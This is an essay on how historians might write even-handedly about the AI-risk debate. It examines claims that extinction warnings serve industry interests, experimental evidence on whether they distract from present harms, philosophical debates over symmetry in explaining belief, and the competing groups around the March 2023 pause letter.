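The GPT-2 episode still affects how people receive new warnings. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. When Anthropic later released the model with added safeguards, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company had "played the media like a fiddle", and cited GPT-2 as the precedent.

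The GPT-2 precedent is weaker than Marcus suggests. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had sat in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, whereas OpenAI had published only samples of GPT-2's text. Nor was the later release of Mythos a reversal, since The Decoder had already reported that Anthropic intended to release such models more widely once it had safeguards. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agrees that withholding GPT-2 was a mistake, but warns against remembering that OpenAI "looked silly" while forgetting exactly why.

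### Does talk of extinction serve AI companies?

Some critics think the whole AI industry profits from frightening people. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues this in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which cast doubt on evidence of harm. By talking about future catastrophes, Kayser-Bril argues, AI companies make present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggest that only they can control what they have built.

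Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in training more powerful models, but none of them paused. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had adopted. He says that within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

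This shows that the warning reached powerful people and that some who gave it didn't act on it, but not that companies spread it to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have found such a plan. He also attributes the May 2023 statement on extinction to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a non-profit organised it, and they were two of its hundreds of signatories. The timing can also support the opposite conclusion, that talk of extinction didn't spare the companies regulation. The 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4, while the law that passed in 2024 did, with extra duties for companies that make the most powerful ones.

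A simpler version of the argument is that fear sells. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and thinks executives have merely switched from warning of extinction to warning of mass unemployment. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) has more specific evidence. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 contained a frightening story about the model but left out the prompts and human help behind it. Prominent writers repeated the story. Whatever OpenAI intended, the omission made its product look more capable and more sinister than it was.

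Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) concedes that such warnings sound like hypocrisy or marketing when they come from companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed AI up. But it argues that these companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they may be warning about something real that nobody else can see yet. That is plausible, but it means outsiders have to take the companies' word for it.

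Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech, extended the argument to critics who have nothing to sell. In a 2021 essay he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's inflated claims about a technology but presents them as dangers. For example, someone who warns that online advertising can control people's minds is also telling advertisers that it works. Bareis and colleagues cite a related idea, David Brock's "wishful worries", which are problems that "it would be nice to have" compared with the ones people actually face.

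Vinsel's idea matters for even-handed history because a historian can be fair to two sides that share a mistake. If a book gives equal attention to people who expect AI to bring paradise and people who expect it to bring extinction, it includes only people who think AI will be enormously powerful and leaves out those who doubt it.

But criti-hype is a fault only if the claims are inflated. A model that finds flaws experts had missed for 27 years is powerful, and saying so isn't hype. A critic of extinction talk can grant this and still think that such an ability is far from enough to end humanity.

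The companies' record on legislation fits less well with the idea that extinction talk is good for business, because fear of catastrophe also inspired legislation that they fought. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement, helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models and made their developers liable for catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

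Kayser-Bril could answer that a cynical company would issue warnings, which cost nothing, and resist binding rules, which are expensive. That may be true of some companies. But if the theory fits companies that support safety laws as well as those that oppose them, lobbying can't test it. Internal documents like the ones that exposed the tobacco companies would be better evidence.

People in the industry also disagree about AI risk. Bareis and colleagues write that Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, yet Andreessen had called AI risk a cult. People who fear extinction also make accusations against the companies. In Nolan's article, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says OpenAI is trying to "minimize real government oversight".

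### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics such as Kayser-Bril assume that people who worry about extinction will worry less about what AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

Three groups of participants each read five short news items. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years,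 and how significant they would be.

The items about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of present harms did not fall compared with the control group, as they would have if the items had distracted people from those harms.

| Rating of present harms | Change in an earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
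|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Significance if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 is clearly more than chance once Hoes and Gilardi correct for the many hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction in the table, narrowly misses that standard, and it disappeared when they repeated the test with more people. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

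However, the "significance" scale may not measure much. Participants rated existential catastrophes and present harms as about equally significant if they happened, which is strange because existential catastrophes include human extinction.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, takes the study to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her caution is justified, because a few headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage, and participants who rate each danger separately can rate them all highly. The experiments also don't show how legislators, editors and funders divide their limited time, space and money.

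Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give another reason to doubt that extinction crowds out the public's other worries. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised concern about AI. They argue that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public engagement, though they wrote before the surge of attention in September 2026.

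Unwarranted alarm can do harm even if it distracts nobody. It can lead to expensive rules against a danger that isn't there, or keep useful tools from people who would have used them well. It can also make people less willing to believe the next warning, which may be sound, as Marcus's use of the GPT-2 warning against the Mythos one suggests.

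## Does honest history require even-handedness, and of what kind?

An even-handed history of AI risk can help people dismiss a sound warning or make a baseless one look respectable. Historians who know this may still write even-handedly if they think every alternative is less honest. Whether they are right depends on what they set aside to be even-handed, because a historian can ignore how a dispute turned out and still assess how good the evidence was at the time.

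### The case for using one test

Suppose an AI system kills many people in 2040, and a historian later tries to explain why Nick Bostrom was worried in 2014. "Because he was right" would not explain it, since an event in 2040 can't cause a belief 26 years earlier. Bostrom's arguments, training and colleagues would have been the same if the disaster had never happened.

Historians of settled disputes can look up who was right, even if they choose to ignore it. Nobody can do this yet for AI risk, so a one-sided history written today rests on its author's forecast. A historian who expects a catastrophe would attribute the warnings to evidence and the reassurances to financial interests. A historian who expects none could use the same letters and interviews to do the reverse. If either changed their mind next year, they would have to rewrite their account of 2014 without having learned anything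 new about 2014. Steve Fuller objects to hindsight as "the present exerting illegitimate control over our understanding of the past", and a one-sided history of AI risk would give that control to a guess about the future.

An even-handed history is also easier to check. If the historian discounts a worried philosopher's views because of a grant, readers can see whether the historian equally discounts an optimistic financier's views because of an investment in AI. Readers in both camps can check this without sharing the historian's forecast.

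These are good reasons not to explain a belief by its outcome, but they don't show that historians should ignore how well supported the belief was. The main philosophical objection to David Bloor's symmetry rule concerns this second point.

### Does good evidence explain belief?

Larry Laudan thought historians should explain rational beliefs by the reasons for them and keep social causes for the rest. The historian William Lynch (2022), in *Does Post-truth Expand or Restrict Political Choice?*, describes the picture of science behind this view, in which society either gives scientists the freedom to judge evidence or gets in their way. (He is not the Michael Lynch who defended the symmetry rule after 2016.)

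Imagine two engineers in 2014 who both think machine translation is about to become very good. One has tested it on thousands of sentences, and the other has read a company's press release. Bad test results would have changed the first engineer's mind but not the second's. A historian who wrote only that both were "influenced by their sources" would miss the most important difference between them.

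Bloor answers that his rule includes evidence among the causes it covers, so a historian can and should describe the tests. The rule also discourages historians from stopping there, which matters because people with the same evidence often disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and knew the same research, but by 2023 Hinton was alarmed and LeCun wasn't. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said he worried because he was "mildly depressed". The arguments alone can't explain why Hinton was alarmed and LeCun wasn't, but a historian who cited only Hinton's low spirits would have to ignore the arguments he gave.

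Laudan is right that historians need to judge the quality of evidence, and Bloor is right that they need to do it for everyone. Historians can do both by asking what would have changed each person's mind. To answer, they need to know how good the evidence was in 2014 or 2023, but not whether the person's belief was true.

### Is the historian responsible for misuse?

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists should consider the consequences of being wrong. In one of her examples, pathologists examined liver slides from rats fed dioxin and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Calling a doubtful growth harmless could leave people exposed to a poison, and calling it cancer could lead to expensive, unnecessary rules. Since someone has to classify the growth, Douglas thinks scientists should weigh both harms when they choose how much evidence to require. Philosophers call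 this the argument from inductive risk.

Her argument is about mistakes, whereas a historian's sentence can mislead even when it is true. But the duty to consider foreseeable harm seems to apply here too. If historians know that many readers will take "both sides had reasons and motives" to mean "nobody knows", they can't call the misreading an accident.

Hammersley (2017), in *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, defends a narrower duty, which he takes from the sociologist Max Weber. Researchers should aim only at factual knowledge and try to stop their political and moral commitments from distorting it. Hammersley accepts that the findings may help one side more than another, but he thinks research not designed to favour a side is unlikely to do so systematically. If Scott, Richards and Martin are right, even-handed studies of live disputes do systematically favour one side.

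Douglas's argument doesn't settle which misuse to prevent. Someone who expects a catastrophe will worry most about dismissal, and someone who expects AI to cure diseases will worry most about alarm, so weighing those harms again depends on the historian's forecast. Historians can largely avoid this by choosing precautions that would help an honest reader in either camp, such as a sentence on how experts disagree. Leaving out a donor to protect a warning's credibility wouldn't be such a precaution.

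### Can a historian take a side?

Naomi Oreskes openly agrees with climate scientists, yet Collins and colleagues treat her book with Erik Conway as a model of careful research. Readers who dislike its account of the doubt campaigns can still check the documents.

Oreskes and Conway didn't have to forecast anything, because the scientists had already agreed and the campaigners had left written records. A historian of AI could take a side in the same way on a narrower question, such as whether a company hid the results of a safety test. Researchers have reached no comparable agreement on whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe.

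Historians can still say in a preface what they expect to happen, which helps readers watch for bias. The history becomes one-sided only if they use that opinion to decide whose beliefs to explain by evidence and whose to explain by something else.

### Lynch against Fuller

William Lynch and Steve Fuller argued about symmetry in four articles published in 2021 and 2022. Fuller describes symmetry as "representing all agents from their standpoint" and then studying the clash between them. He wants to extend it from the study of disputes to public life. He offers a table that translates one person's "expert consensus" into another's "groupthink", and one person's "systemic thinking" into another's "conspiracy theory".

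A historian of AI could use a table like this to check a draft. If worried people "claim" and "fear" things while unworried people "explain" and "point out" things, the historian has taken a side without arguing for it.

In his last article, Fuller defends symmetry as a form of fairness. He compares it to the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose a society's rules without knowing what place they will have in it. His example is LaMDA, a Google language model. The engineer Blake Lemoine declared it sentient in 2022, and Google put him on leave. Fuller argues that a fair test of sentience can't depend on whether the candidate is made of neurons or silicon, because that would decide the case in advance.

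Lynch thinks this kind of fairness gives everyone equal standing whether or not they know anything. He complains that Fuller treats the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 as a disagreement between two readings of the Constitution that both deserve a hearing.

Lynch also blames symmetry. He writes that it gave sociologists of science a "professional aversion to ideology critique", which is the study of how beliefs serve powerful interests. He argues that if there are no good reasons to prefer one claim to another, scholars can only accept whatever experts decide, as he thinks Harry Collins does, or reject all expertise as an unfair monopoly, as Fuller does. Lynch would prefer to ask who benefits. He points out that popular doubt about science usually has a dissenting expert behind it, often a physicist working outside their own field, whose views suit companies that oppose regulation.

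Lynch is right about Fuller. A judge needs an impartial test but also has to reach a verdict. Similarly, a historian who has heard everyone fairly hasn't yet helped readers judge whom to trust.

His case against symmetry is weaker, partly because of his own account of symmetry's history. He says Bloor's programme originally used social interests to explain beliefs, and that later scholars such as Steve Woolgar and Bruno Latour dropped interests when they extended symmetry. A historian who follows Bloor's version can therefore ask who benefits from fear of AI, provided they ask the same about calm.

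### The middle position

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans want scholars to use symmetry to explain how scientists end a dispute, but not to decide whose expertise counts while the dispute is going on. Governments often have to act before anyone knows the truth, so scholars should be able to say who has relevant expertise and how far those experts agree. As Collins and colleagues put it, sociologists of science are "experts on the nature of consensus, not the substantive findings of science". A sociologist could report that climate scientists agree, but couldn't claim to have checked their temperature records.

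Expertise in this sense doesn't require a degree. Officials ignored farmworkers who had sprayed the herbicide 2,4,5-T and had evidence of its dangers. Collins and colleagues say the officials' dismissal makes people indignant because the farmworkers had real knowledge to contribute, not just because they were underdogs.

Lynch objects that this position leaves outsiders with no way to challenge experts once they have agreed. For AI risk, the more immediate problem is that the experts haven't agreed, and it isn't clear who counts as one. If farmworkers can count as experts, so can a man the police arrested because of a faulty face match, since he knows something about that system that its designers may not. A historian who follows Collins and Evans can report how each group with some claim to expertise divides, and on what question, but can't say which group to believe about the long-term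 danger.

### Do studies of the two camps explain both in the same way?

Fisher and Severini come closest to an even-handed study of the AI dispute. They divide people into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it, without asking whether it will do harm. They argue that the two camps disagree less about technology than about history, such as whether progress speeds up forever or levels off. This division puts Bostrom, who fears superintelligence, in the same camp as Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who looks forward to merging with it.

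Fisher and Severini trace the transformationalists from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who announced a coming technological "singularity" in 1983, through Kurzweil to today's AI executives. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead, but Fisher and Severini suspect that the respondents' answers reflected the same ideas. Only 31 per cent of the people contacted replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators ran.

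Fisher and Severini give less history of the sceptics, who they think mostly reached their views separately, but they do criticise them. Theodore Modis, for example, a forecaster who thinks growth always levels off, predicted in 2005 that internet use would settle at about 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent. Fisher and Severini also blame academics for refusing to discuss the distant future, which left the subject to enthusiasts.

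The conclusion is less balanced. Fisher and Severini stress the "high argumentative burden" on transformationalists and say the strongest version of their view relies on a sort of "faith in technology". Part of this is fair, because someone who calls a change inevitable has more to prove than someone who says we can't tell. But some sceptics make equally strong claims. The philosopher John Searle held that only biology can produce a mind. Fisher and Severini don't say that his view rests on faith, even though by their own account nobody can settle that question scientifically.

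Other studies explain only one camp's views, or explain the two camps' views differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that 63 per cent of the AI experts surveyed didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources. It also found that 58 per cent didn't know "scalable oversight", ways of supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check. Experts who knew such terms tended to be more worried, and the study suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

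This approach repeats the old sociology of error, treating the sceptics as it treated opponents of fluoridation. The correlation could equally arise because worried people seek out articles about their worry. An even-handed survey would also test whether the worried experts could explain the sceptics' best arguments.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the culture of AI safety by observing its forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that they found a close-knit community with its own jargon, which relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks everyone thinking alike. This may well be true, but trust, reputation and jargon matter in university computer science departments too. Without a matching study of people who dismiss the danger, readers can't tell whether these habits explain the worry or are common to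 research communities. Apolline Taillandier's 2021 article on the stories transhumanists tell about the future also covers a single movement. Studying one group is reasonable, but someone who read only these studies would learn far more about how people come to fear AI than about how others come to feel safe.

### The letter of March 2023

The dispute over one open letter shows how a historian could treat everyone alike. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier the same month. It called on governments to force the laboratories to stop if they would not do so themselves. The letter asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, take all the jobs, or eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

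A week later, Kahn (2023) reported the first signatories in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The institute now lists 31,810 signatures. Some early ones were fake, including those of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that most of the signatories it covers didn't share the letter's apocalyptic fears, and almost none had signed with much hope of a pause. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. The signatories worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and people growing too attached to chatbots. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the whole business "just bad engineering".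 Several simply wanted regulators or the public to pay attention. This was a small study for a university course, and people who reply to students may differ from people who don't, but it is much better evidence of why people signed than the letter itself.

LeCun and Andrew Ng explained their opposition to the letter in an online conversation on 7 April, advertised as *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). Ng thought it implausible that an AI would outwit billions of people for decades, perhaps centuries. LeCun compared making superhuman AI safe to designing seat belts before anyone had built a car.

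A third group thought the letter was about the wrong dangers. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its authors, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, objected. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that use it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". These critics also rejected the industry's reassurances, since they wanted regulators to hold companies accountable for harms they were already causing.

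A historian can ask the same questions about all three groups.

| | Signatories | LeCun and Ng | "Stochastic Parrots" authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What had they seen?** | GPT-4, and companies racing to release models that nobody fully understood | Decades of AI research and several waves of hype, including Ng's own over-optimism about self-driving cars | Biased and harmful results from systems already in use |
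| **What did they have at stake?** | Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor, and some signatories ran AI companies that competed with OpenAI | LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Ng ran a company that taught AI | Mitchell worked for the AI company Hugging Face, and Gebru ran DAIR, an institute that studied these harms |
| **What did they want to protect?** | Time to prepare | Useful products and freedom to do research | People whom AI was already harming |

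Interests explain some people's positions better than others'. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argues that a pause aimed at OpenAI would have let its rivals catch up. That may be why some executives signed, but it can't explain why the retired professors did. Gebru and Mitchell had left Google amid a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. This may have made them quicker to suspect large companies, but the dispute began because they were already critical.

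The historian should then ask how good each group's evidence was in the spring of 2023. The signatories could show that AI was improving quickly and that its makers didn't understand it well. Stuart Russell, a signatory, had asked Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher who had studied GPT-4, whether it had developed goals of its own. Bubeck replied, "We have no idea." His answer is a good reason for caution but not evidence that GPT-4 had goals. The letter's notes cited mostly theoretical work, such as Bostrom's book, to support the risk of a later loss of control, and they gave no reason to think six months would be long enough to fix anything.

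LeCun and Ng had good evidence that language models learned differently from people. LeCun pointed out that a person reading eight hours a day would need about 22,000 years to finish a model's training text, while a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. This showed that the models learned inefficiently, but not that they would stay far behind people. LeCun had no doubt that machines would match human intelligence within a few decades, so the seat-belt comparison is less reassuring than it sounds.

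The critics had the strongest evidence, because the harms they described had already happened. Scientific American lists wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. But evidence of these harms doesn't rule out a catastrophe later.

The next item is a dated statement of expert opinion. The closest in time is the AI Impacts survey, from about six months after the letter, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent. That figure doesn't show how many researchers supported a pause, since people can fear a danger and still dislike the proposed remedy.

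Finally, the historian can record what has happened since, as long as they don't use it to explain what people believed in 2023. The laboratories didn't pause. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", though Bostrom's readers might dispute that. In 2025 the institute went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe, a call that more than 134,000 people have signed.

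Models far more powerful than GPT-4 haven't caused a catastrophe, though the letter's worst fears concerned what machines might "eventually" do. Those models are also far more capable than LeCun's remarks about superficial understanding suggested. Among the critics, Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still denies that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had complained in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that the letter misdescribed real problems, now call AI transformative, while still arguing that people and institutions will set the pace.

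### What "two sides" would have hidden

Many accounts of the letter described only two sides, people who feared AI and people who didn't. Gebru, Bender and Mitchell don't fit on either side, and neither does Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser. VentureBeat quotes her as saying that a policy group she belonged to agreed that present harms and uncertain future ones both "warrant urgent attention".

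The two-sided version also hides how much the three groups agreed on. The letter asked for outside audits, public money for safety research, and watermarks to identify material made by AI. "Stochastic Parrots" had already proposed something similar to the watermarks, and Techdirt quotes its authors supporting them. Ng liked the idea of more auditing and more public funding for research, and LeCun favoured regulating products but not research. A legislator could have drafted a modest bill that all three groups would have tolerated.

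A two-sided account that sorted people by whether they signed the pause letter would have put some of them in the wrong camp. It would have counted Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, among the believers in catastrophe because he signed, but he told Struckman and Kupiec that he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter and that "doomsday is not upon us". It would have counted Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about catastrophe, among the sceptics. Fortune (2023) reported that he opposed the pause because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here".
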